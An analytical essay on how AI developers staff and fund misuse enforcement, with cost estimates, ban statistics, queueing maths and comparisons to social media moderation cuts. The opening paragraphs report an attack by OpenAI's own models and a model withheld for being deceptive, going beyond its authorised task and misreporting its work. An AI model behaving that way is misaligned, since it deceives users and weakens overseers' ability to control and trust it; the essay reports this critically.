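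Safety concerns did slow OpenAI down that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training of new models for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it inside the company. The release of its Astra model slipped by some weeks, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Only days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI was reacting to an attack by its own models that it had taken a week to discover, and a company may well listen to its safety staff only after an accident.

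The GPT-6.1 Astra case is more informative because the problem came up in testing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain explained that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested how well it kept to its authorised task and how well it reported what it had done.

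This is good evidence that safety staff at a frontier developer can affect a release. Their test results were the reason a product with a planned launch month did not go on sale. The safety teams reported to research at the time, which counts against critics who expected that arrangement to deprive the teams of leverage.

The delay is weaker evidence that safety staff can overrule anyone. Outsiders cannot tell a chief executive who takes good advice from one who has no choice. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful, since the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier and a stock market listing was ahead. The wait was not very long either, as the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A delay that lasted many months and let a competitor take the lead would be stronger evidence.

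The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was also the model's own conduct. Misuse staff might find it harder to get a release stopped, because they worry about what customers will do with a model that works as intended. Unlike a deceptive assistant, which is a bad product for every customer, a model that is useful to fraudsters may be an excellent product for everyone else.

### Departures and dismissals

Abuse investigators carry a lot of knowledge in their heads, such as which warning signs turned out to be harmless and which colleague can get a feature switched off at night. A company can replace everyone who leaves and still lose this knowledge.

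OpenAI has lost many senior safety people. Besides Heidecke, the departures in 2026 included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, also left. By aidatumpoint's count, Heidecke was the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. Little can be learned from these departures about turnover among ordinary staff. A company with 200 safety employees and 10% annual turnover would lose 20 of them a year, and the public would hear about very few. But new leaders tend to reorganise, so turnover at the top can unsettle a team even if everyone else stays.

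Public resignations give outsiders a rare but one-sided view of these companies. In February 2026 the lead of Anthropic's safeguards research resigned, and researchers left OpenAI at about the same time. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that those leaving the two companies warned of risks. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and published an essay on its culture. People who leave happy rarely publish their reasons, and current employees who disagree with a former colleague's account may not be free to say so.

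OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, led to a public dispute in October. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers disputed this in a public letter to the company's leaders. Korbak said the job included talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that the company had objected to how Korbak did so. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

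Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. An AI developer has secrets to protect, including details that would help people get around its safeguards. But the dismissals could affect the remaining staff even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose may keep quiet about a problem, and even a large safety team is of little use if its members don't raise problems.

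### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Many did this in public on X, where Grok answers users' posts. xAI then restricted what the image tool could do.

xAI reportedly had a safety team of only two or three people, so it is tempting to blame the lack of staff. More people would have helped. Testers could have tried the obvious requests before launch, and reviewers could have removed images and banned repeat offenders sooner. But reviewing is a poor defence against a tool that makes images automatically. Suppose the tool produced one abusive image a second and a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each. A reviewer would get through 960 in an eight-hour shift, and xAI would need 90 such shifts a day merely to look at them all. By then the images would already exist.

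The most important decisions were made earlier, about whether Grok should edit photographs of strangers at all, whether it should refuse to undress them, and whether the results should appear in public. One person with the authority to say no could have prevented more harm than those 90 reviewers. The company's eventual remedy, restricting the tool, was also a product decision.

However, understaffing and bad product decisions can have the same cause. If the allegations in Devin Kim's lawsuit are true, until a few months before the images spread, xAI employed an engineer who wanted guardrails on Grok but could not impose them. Ten more engineers in the same position might also have been unable to impose them.

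OpenAI, by contrast, indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026 after people inside the company objected on safety and mental health grounds, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) in The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed. The age-checking software made too many mistakes, and advisers feared that the chatbot could encourage suicide. Investors also had doubts, so the safety objections may not have been decisive. Erotic conversation for adults is also much less clearly wrong than sexual images of people who did not consent. But the objections came before launch, when OpenAI could still act on them without hiring reviewers.

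## Money, contractors and automated enforcement

No frontier developer is known to publish what it spends on handling misuse. In 2026 the most likely place to find such a figure was Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. But the costs that reporters have taken from the filing are broad totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that total for the first half of the year, along with a $72.388 billion accounting charge on the company's financing arrangements. The article gives no separate figure for safeguards.

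Anthropic's spending on safeguards probably falls under several headings. Classifiers need the same kind of machines as Claude, so their cost is presumably counted under compute and infrastructure. The salaries of analysts and investigators would be counted elsewhere, together with those of other staff. The totals are so large that an investor would not notice if Anthropic doubled or halved its Safeguards team.

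### A rough payroll for OpenAI

An estimate of OpenAI's spending on safety salaries has to start from the staff of about 200 that Kolter described in court and a salary from the company's job pages. OpenAI's listing for a *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* in San Francisco offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year, plus shares. At that salary, 200 people would cost about $38 million to $42 million a year, excluding shares.

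Salary is only part of what an employee costs, and some of the 200 surely earn more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Those figures come from an audited statement made public by the writer Ed Zitron, not in an official filing. The table compares the revenue with three guesses at the cost per person.

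| Assumed yearly cost per person | Cost of 200 people | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $189,000–$210,000 (advertised salary only) | $38–42 million | 0.3% |
| $400,000 (salary, shares, benefits, office) | $80 million | 0.6% |
| $1 million (many highly paid researchers) | $200 million | 1.5% |

All three rows are estimates, and OpenAI has confirmed none of them. The pay estimate for 200 people relies on one advertisement for someone with five to eight years' experience, which is weak evidence. The staff count dates from May 2026 and the revenue from the year before, so the current share is lower if sales have grown. Kolter's count of 200 also corresponds only loosely to the staff who deal with misuse.

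Still, none of these corrections is likely to make a small number large. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Another 200 people at $400,000 each would have raised the company's costs by about 0.2%. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. If trust and safety teams at these two companies are too small, the cost of salaries is probably not the reason. Few people know both how malware works and how to build a case against whoever is writing it, and new staff need training. Managers may also expect software to do the job soon.

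The job opening is on a team that OpenAI is building to expand its advertising business safely. That team can easily argue for a bigger budget, because fraudulent advertisements put off honest advertisers. An investigator who looks for weapons recipes in private chats mostly protects people who will never be OpenAI's customers, and so has to argue for funding on other grounds.

### The computing bill

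Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion a year later. Part of that pays for safeguards, including classifiers. A classifier that is itself a language model uses computing power for every word it reads of the user's prompt, the answer or both. Engineers call this extra computing the overhead, and measure it as a percentage of the computing needed to answer customers without the safeguard.

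The overhead depends on how large the classifier is compared with the main model, how many classifiers run at once and how much of the traffic they read. The reported figures do not include how Anthropic's $8.945 billion was split between answering customers and training and research. If half went on answering customers, a 1% overhead would cost about $45 million for six months, and a 25% overhead about $1.1 billion. Even $45 million is more than OpenAI's 200 safety staff would earn in a full year at the advertised rate.

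Engineers can reduce the cost of screening by doing it in two steps. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Suppose the small classifier adds 1% to the computing, and the large one would add 25% if it checked everything. If the small one passes on 5% of the traffic, the total overhead is 1% plus 5% of 25%, or 2.25%. However, anything the small classifier misses never reaches the large one.

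Computing power has also been scarce. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed $2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. During such a shortage, running a classifier either uses machines that could be serving a paying customer or requires the company to rent more at the higher price. Managers who want to save money can switch to a smaller classifier without dismissing anyone.

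At other times the extra computing may cost almost nothing. Tully counted $630 billion in infrastructure deals, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, whether or not it uses the machines. If some are idle at night, the Safeguards team could use them to search old conversations for abuse that the first screening missed.

A developer's computing bills are an unreliable measure of its safety effort. An engineer who gets the same protection from a classifier a tenth of the size cuts computing spending on safety by 90%.

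### What bans cost in lost sales

Developers also lose some customers when they enforce their rules. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. The low end is more than eight times the highest payroll estimate for OpenAI's safety staff.

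Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, which may be well before anyone notices a violation, so in the short run a developer earns money by being slow to catch a paying customer who breaks its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the estimate covers sales up to the point where the company limited or ended a customer's access. Those sales average roughly $6 million to $9 million a day over nine months.

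Those sums overstate the incentive, because they are revenue rather than profit and serving these customers used scarce computing power. Some outside experts told Fried's publication, Axios, that much of the rule-breaking was distillation, which Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop because it helps competitors. The company has less to gain from banning a paying customer who defrauds strangers, and the estimate doesn't separate the two kinds of customer.

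Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts in August and September 2026. It expects the share of its revenue that comes from rule-breakers to shrink, and it warned investors that the effort could slow its growth. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't prove that Anthropic is giving up revenue. But it does provide a rough estimate of how much revenue enforcement could cost, which is far more than Anthropic spends on the people who carry it out. The estimate leaves out violations Anthropic has not yet detected.

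### From 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million

Anthropic reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. That is almost eight times as many, a much faster increase than any company could match by hiring.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
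| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The 11.4 million figure counts banned accounts, whether or not their users committed a crime. Anthropic may ban an account for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on where Claude is available, and it doesn't publish how many bans fall under each. A ban for trying to use Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as one for asking for help with a bomb. Some people open new accounts after being banned, so a single spammer could account for hundreds of bans. A throwaway account that never sent a message counts as much as the account of a large business customer that spent months distilling the model.

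The eightfold rise could therefore reflect more abuse, better detection, a campaign against users in unsupported regions, or a single burst of automated registrations, and the published totals do not show which. The totals also do not reflect the stricter enforcement of August and September, which came after the reporting period ended.

People appealed against about the same share of Anthropic's bans in both periods, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed in the second. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people as it relied more on software. Or it may have handled appeals more carefully or more generously, or corrected a single faulty rule that had wrongly banned thousands of people at once. Some appeals decided in 2026 may also concern bans from 2025.

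The number of mistaken bans among the 11.4 million is unknown. Anthropic reversed 42,000. If the 10.6% rate applied to every ban, the total would be about 1.2 million, but that is probably much too high, since people who feel wronged are more likely to appeal than people who run fake accounts. Some innocent users, though, open a new account or go to a competitor instead of appealing.

### How many reviewers the bans would need

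The estimates of how many reviewers OpenAI's 1.2 billion users might require came from a simple formula, which also works for Anthropic's bans:

reviewers = cases × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per reviewer

If a person had spent five minutes looking at each of the 11.4 million accounts, the work would have taken 950,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 900 hours in six months, so the job would have needed about 1,056 people. At the same rate, the 1.45 million bans of the previous six months would have needed 134.

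| Work in the first half of 2026 | Cases | Reviewers at 1 minute each | At 5 minutes | At 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ban | 11,400,000 | 211 | 1,056 | 4,222 |
| One ban in 100 | 114,000 | 2 | 11 | 42 |
| Every appeal | 398,000 | 7 | 37 | 147 |

Olson counted a little over 11,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together, so 1,056 reviewers at Anthropic alone would have been hard to overlook. Almost certainly, either software made most of the bans or a person approved them in large batches. Staff could then handle appeals and check a sample of the automatic decisions, which, judging by the table, would take dozens of people.

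Counting bans also misses the cases where a reviewer checks a flagged account and finds nothing wrong. These can outnumber the real violations, because almost all users are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers will have to open about 1,090 conversations, about 1,000 of them harmless, to find those 90. At five minutes each, that takes about 91 hours.

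Suppose engineers improve the classifier until it wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000. The reviewers then open 190 conversations instead of 1,090, finish in 16 hours, and find the same amount of abuse. A few engineers could therefore replace most of a review team. Making the existing classifier less sensitive is a cheaper way to reduce the number of harmless conversations flagged, but it also misses more abuse. Both methods reduce the number of reviewers needed, so staffing figures alone don't show which one a developer used.

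Sometimes a single decision can settle many cases. In 2023 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received a million reports in a day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) notes that staff could manage only because software grouped the reports automatically. Child safety organisations worry that generative AI could produce a similar number of images that are all different. Grouping would then help much less, and the formula would apply almost in full.

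### Workers on someone else's payroll

Staff at outside contractors may read flagged conversations, answer routine appeals or label the examples that engineers use to train classifiers. Counts of a developer's employees normally omit these workers, and so does the payroll estimate for OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's listing for the advertising post, the analyst will work with external partners, set up quality frameworks and improve enforcement through "frontline enablement". This sounds like organising the work of a larger group of reviewers, although the listing doesn't identify who employs them. If they work for contractors, that would fit with Denain and Hutcheson's suggestion that developers outsource their labelling.

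Contractors can cost much less than staff. A salary of $200,000 for 1,800 hours a year works out at $111 an hour, so 950,000 hours of review would cost about $106 million. At a hypothetical contractor's rate of $25 an hour, the same work would cost about $24 million. A developer can also end a contract more easily than dismiss its own staff, which matters when the number of cases might rise eightfold in six months or fall by half after a classifier update.

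Labelling is better suited to contract work than reviewing is. A new type of scam may require thousands of labelled examples one month and hardly any the next. A classifier trained on those examples can stay in use after the labellers leave, whereas a reviewer's decision usually settles one case.

Contractors have drawbacks for difficult cases. Private chats are sensitive, and each extra firm with access to them increases the risk of a leak. An outside reviewer may not know whom to call about a strange case, or may have a quota that discourages spending an hour on it. A developer could give contractors proper access, training and time, but that would reduce the savings from using them.

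A developer that automates detection can, without hiring anybody, increase the need for human work at organisations it doesn't pay. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation, of which 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. (For the previous six months it published a count of 5,005 "pieces of content", so the apparent tripling may be partly due to the change of unit.) Anthropic's reports are few compared with the more than 20 million that Kelley and colleagues give for NCMEC in 2024, but somebody at NCMEC or in a police force may still have to find out who the child in an image is.

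### What happens when reviewers are nearly always busy

The reviewer formula gives the number of people who could get through the work if it arrived at a steady rate, which it never does. A reviewer who takes five minutes a case can handle 12 an hour. If no cases arrive between nine and ten o'clock and 24 arrive between ten and eleven, the average is 12 an hour, but 12 cases are still waiting at eleven because the reviewer had nothing to work on during the first hour.

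The busier the reviewer, the fewer gaps there are in which to catch up. For one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer opens a case:

wait = minutes per case × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of working time that cases take up. With five-minute cases, the waits are:

| Busy share | Average wait |
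|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Raising the share of time a reviewer is busy from 50% to 80% adds a quarter of an hour to the wait. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than six and a half hours, though the reviewer has only about 4% more work. A team that is busy 80% of the time can respond to a threat the same afternoon, unlike one that is busy 99% of the time, but it looks overstaffed and less efficient to a finance department.

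Larger teams have shorter waits when each reviewer is equally busy. If ten reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time share one queue, the average wait is a little over three minutes, compared with 45 minutes for one reviewer working alone, because one of the ten is usually about to finish a case. If they are busy 99% of the time, the average wait rises to 48 minutes. Sharing a queue shortens waits this much only if any reviewer can take any case. If Anthropic's specialist analysts cannot cover for one another, ten of them will have waits closer to those of several small teams. A developer that wants quick expert decisions at night has to pay for analysts who are idle for part of their shift.

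When a team's workload exceeds 100% of its capacity, the queue keeps growing, so the wait has no stable average. If 5% more cases arrive than the team can handle, each 40-hour week adds two hours of work to the backlog. After ten weeks, a new case waits half a working week.

Anthropic's appeals illustrate how quickly a team's workload can exceed its capacity. If its staff had handled the 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 by hand and been busy 80% of the time, they could have handled 65,000 at full capacity. When 398,000 arrived in the next six months, the same staff would have left 333,000 unopened. Anthropic must have added people or software, spent less time on each appeal, or let a backlog build up. Its help page has warned users of slow replies, so there was probably some backlog, but the company publishes no waiting times.

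An overloaded team can also shorten its queue in ways nobody outside would notice. Reviewers can spend three minutes on a case instead of five. Their managers can raise the score at which the classifier flags a conversation, or let the software ban people without human review. The waiting time then looks fine, and the damage appears later as missed abuse or wrongly banned users.

### Cases that software leaves to people

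A single hard case can take a lot of staff time. If each of the dozen or so OpenAI employees who reportedly debated the Tumbler Ridge account spent an hour on it, they used as much time as about 144 five-minute reviews. Nobody could have predicted this from the average minutes per case, and faster software would not have shortened the discussion.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If each took 12 hours of staff time, they would have taken 2,400 hours, or the working time of five or six people that quarter. But staff also have to discuss the cases they decide not to refer. If they discussed ten accounts for every one they referred, the work would need about 53 people, all of them senior enough for the company to trust their judgement.

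OpenAI's looser criteria for referrals since the shooting have probably added to this work. Reviewers can no longer close a case quickly just because the user named no target, means or time. They have to decide whether a vague, violent conversation is a plan, a fantasy or a draft of a novel. More staff would let OpenAI give each decision proper attention, but it would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, given that each one sends the police after someone who has done nothing.

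Specialists elsewhere in trust and safety describe a similar division between easy and hard cases. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held five one-day workshops in Asia, Europe and North America between March 2024 and January 2025. The 43 participants came from companies, civil society and universities and worked on child safety, elections, harassment, scams or violent extremism. They were not a representative sample. Few of their remarks concern AI developers' own enforcement teams, but their experience is relevant because they deal with what gets past those teams.

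One child safety expert said the workload had grown by "sometimes a couple of hundred percent more a year" while resources stagnated. If the workload grew by 200% a year, a team with the same staff and methods would have a third as much time for each case after one year and a ninth after two. Participants in every field thought that generative AI had made harmful material quicker to produce, and many thought it was also the only realistic way to keep up. They hoped it would sort reports, spare reviewers the most disturbing images and cover languages for which platforms often have no human moderators.

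Some participants expected AI to learn to handle complex and ambiguous cases, while others thought people would remain essential for coded language and for material that is harmless in one context and a threat in another. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so software can probably handle some cases that needed a person then. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that a core of hard cases will remain for some time, because the difficulty there was deciding what to do about a user whose messages everyone could read.

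A harassment expert feared that executives would misunderstand the job of the moderators who remain once software handles the obvious hate speech. Those moderators are left with material that looks innocent on a spreadsheet, which makes it "so much easier to fire all of their moderators". To illustrate the risk, suppose a team receives 100,000 cases, of which 90,000 are easy and take two minutes each, and 10,000 are hard and take 20. The easy cases take 180,000 minutes in total and the hard ones 200,000. If software handles every easy case, the number of cases falls by 90% but the work falls by only 47%. A manager who cut the staff by 90% to match would leave enough people for about a fifth of the hard cases.

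Moderators also benefit from easy cases. Another harassment expert admitted, "I really like hitting the ban button easily," and pointed out that moderators learn a platform's rules by handling simple cases and discussing them with colleagues. If software handles all the simple cases, a new reviewer's first case might be as difficult as Tumbler Ridge.

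## What happened when social media companies cut moderation staff

Social media companies have assigned far more people to handling abuse than any AI developer is known to have done. In January 2024, Meta and TikTok each told the US Senate that it had about 40,000 people working on safety, roughly 200 times Kolter's figure for OpenAI. Both companies have since started replacing reviewers with AI. Twitter, now X, cut a third of its trust and safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and YouTube had to operate with far fewer reviewers during the pandemic in 2020. These episodes give some idea of what such staff achieve, although in most of them the company changed many other things at the same time.

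### From 10,000 people to 40,000

Meta (2024) told senators in written answers that the number of people working on safety and security had grown after 2016, doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 by 2018, reaching 35,000 by 2020 and passing 40,000 by 2022. Google hired or reassigned people on a similar scale. YouTube wrote in a blog post that more than 10,000 people across Google were detecting, reviewing and removing content.

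The best-known totals come from a Senate hearing on child sexual exploitation on January 31, 2024, where the chief executives of Discord, Snap, TikTok, X and Meta testified (Hendrix, Iyer and Miller, 2024, *Transcript*). In written testimony, Meta's Zuckerberg (2024) gave a figure of around 40,000 people and put spending at more than $20 billion since 2016, including around $5 billion in the previous year. TikTok's Shou Chew also claimed 40,000 "safety professionals" and planned to invest more than $2 billion, according to SpaceWar.

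These figures include more than moderators. The senators asked Meta how many employees worked on trust and safety, and Meta answered with a number of "people", including content reviewers, systems engineers and security experts. Many of the reviewers work for outside contractors, so a security expert at headquarters and a contractor in Kenya who watches violent videos could each count as one. SpaceWar blurred this distinction when it reported on the hearing and called the 40,000 Meta "employees".

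Meta's budget works out to $125,000 per person and TikTok's to $50,000. The budgets cover technology as well as staff, so these figures are not average salaries. The two companies had the same headcount, but Meta's budget was 2.5 times as large, so they probably spent their money on quite different mixes of labour and software.

A total as large as 40,000 safety staff can also hide a shortage in one area. Meta told the senators that it could not give a headcount or a budget for its work against child sexual exploitation, because the same teams and tools deal with several kinds of abuse. Around the time of the hearing, OPB's *‘You have blood on your hands,’ Senator tells Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) reported that internal emails showed Zuckerberg declining to hire staff to protect children online.

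### Twitter after the takeover

The best staffing figures for X come from Australia's online safety regulator, which obtained them from the company. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X had made these reductions since the takeover:

| Staff | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff worldwide | A third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
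| Moderators whom X employed directly | More than half |
| Public policy staff worldwide | Almost 80% |

At X, engineers and directly employed moderators left much faster than trust and safety staff as a whole, so the rest of that staff, presumably including moderators who worked for contractors, must have shrunk by less than a third. X thus kept much of its capacity to read posts but lost most of the people who built and maintained the tools for finding them, a difference the overall figure does not show.

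Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, made the most careful attempt to find out whether the platform got worse. They collected English-language posts from the beginning of 2022 to June 9, 2023, at five random five-minute intervals a day. To find hate speech, they searched for posts containing words from a list of slurs, then used Google's Perspective software to discard those that were not very toxic or were sexually explicit. They read 100 posts that matched the slur list before filtering and found 44 clearly hateful, compared with 91 of 100 posts that passed the filter.

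They also needed to know whether people were simply posting more. For this they collected a baseline of ordinary posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell". They then scaled up both samples to estimate weekly totals:

| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with racist slurs | 579 | 822 | +42% |
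| Posts with homophobic slurs | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with transphobic slurs | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

Hate posts became about 38% more common relative to ordinary posts, and the increase lasted for months. There was a large spike in April 2023, when a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman led to a boycott, but the increase was still 44% when Hickey and colleagues excluded the worst week. An outside expert, in an assessment published by Science Media Centre España, considered the long study period a strength because earlier work had covered only the weeks around the purchase.

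Some of the other results are shakier. The researchers collected posts for only 25 minutes a day, under 2% of the week, so the estimate of 115 transphobic posts a week rests on about two collected posts, and the estimate of 418 on about seven. The direction is believable, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. The paper's abstract reports that likes on hate posts doubled, but its results show a 70% rise. For likes on ordinary posts, the paper gives an increase of 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its totals imply 32%. Likes on hate posts grew faster on any of these figures.

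Musk had promised to defeat Twitter's spam bots, so Hickey and colleagues also looked for fake accounts. They searched for groups of accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, shared unusually similar sets of posts, or were active at the same times. None of the three methods showed a significant change in how much these accounts posted. A random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase looked more like bots than 100 from before it, but the difference was not significant when the researchers gave more weight to more active accounts. They found no obvious surge in spam after Twitter lost a third of its moderation staff, which may be because software was already catching most of it.

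### Why the study cannot isolate staffing

Hate speech on Twitter began to rise shortly before Musk bought the company and cut its staff, so the cuts cannot explain all of the increase. Hickey and colleagues suggest that some users were anticipating the looser moderation Musk had promised.

After the purchase, several things besides the staff cuts could each have raised the number of hateful posts on X. The company restored influential accounts that the previous management had suspended for promoting hate. It adopted a policy of leaving more hateful posts up while showing them to fewer people, and in April 2023 it removed protections for transgender people from its rules. Many users left for Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, and those who stayed may have been more willing to tolerate or use slurs. The US midterm elections also took place within weeks of the purchase.

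The count also cannot distinguish more hateful posting from less removal. Moderators affect both, because people post fewer slurs when they expect a ban. The study covered only English posts, which make up about 31% of posts on X, so it could not detect what happened in languages where the company may have lost its only reviewers.

X could have tested whether its staff cuts increased hate speech better than any outsider could. If it lost its Japanese-speaking moderators but kept its Spanish-speaking ones, for example, it could have compared hate speech in the two languages over the same months. Both had the same owner and rules, so any difference would more likely have come from the staffing. Without such a comparison, it is fair to conclude only that hate speech rose during a period that included large staff cuts, and that the cuts may well have contributed.

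### YouTube's months with few reviewers

YouTube offers a better test because its shortage of reviewers came from the COVID-19 pandemic rather than from a new owner with different views about moderation. It sent many reviewers home in March 2020. Normally, software flags suspicious videos and people decide whether they break the rules. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced with fewer reviewers. It could limit its software to flagging what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would reduce mistakes but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove videos without review and accept that many videos that broke no rules would be removed too. YouTube chose the second option, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism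 and child safety.

The quarter before the change and the first full quarter after it looked like this:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed videos | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
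| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The removal totals are from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals and reinstatements from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the extremism figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube called the rise in removals "more than double", but removals rose 87%, from 6.1 million to 11.4 million.

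Appeals rose by 159,000 from the previous quarter and reinstatements rose by 120,000, as if three in four of the additional appeals had succeeded. The number of mistakes must have been higher than the number of reinstatements, since not everyone with a good case appeals. These figures don't include the harmful videos that YouTube caught sooner or would otherwise have missed, so they can't show whether the company made the right choice.

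Appeals against Anthropic's bans also succeeded much more often in 2026. YouTube's experience makes it a little more likely that this happened because software was deciding cases that a person would once have checked.

YouTube limited the damage in two ways. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually lead to a channel's removal, for videos that no person had reviewed. The number of channels it removed stayed at about 2 million. It also moved extra resources to appeals. An AI developer that has to rely on software could likewise make automatic penalties mild and use its few staff to correct them.

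The test is still imperfect. People stuck at home may have uploaded different videos, and the jump in successful appeals reflects YouTube's decision to remove more as well as the loss of reviewers. If YouTube had chosen to remove less, its appeal statistics might have looked excellent while more extremist videos stayed online. By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people. Software has improved greatly since then, so the error rates from 2020 are a poor guide to today's. But a company with more flagged cases than people to check them still has to choose between missing abuse and punishing innocent users.

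### Meta and TikTok turn to AI

Meta first reduced its moderators' work by changing its rules. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech. It would also stop using software to search for less serious violations and rely on user reports instead. A company that forbids less needs fewer people to enforce its rules, and a fall in removals after such a change doesn't show how well the staff were doing their job.

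Meta shifted moderation work from people to AI in 2026. In March, it introduced an AI assistant that helps users report scams and see why a post was removed and how to appeal, and it announced more advanced AI for enforcement (Meta, 2026). By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. Meta hoped to save billions of dollars a year.

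The headline of The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) overstates the plan. Meta plans to have AI take over 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. That doesn't mean it will cut 90% of its moderators, because the cases left for people are likely to take longer to review.

Meta also planned to make teams across the company 60% smaller because of AI. Zuckerberg changed course, but morale had already suffered, Klaric (2026) reported in *The Pulse*, citing a Reuters investigation. The plan suggests that managers at Meta were willing to shrink teams based on what they expected AI to be able to do, though it was not specifically about moderators.

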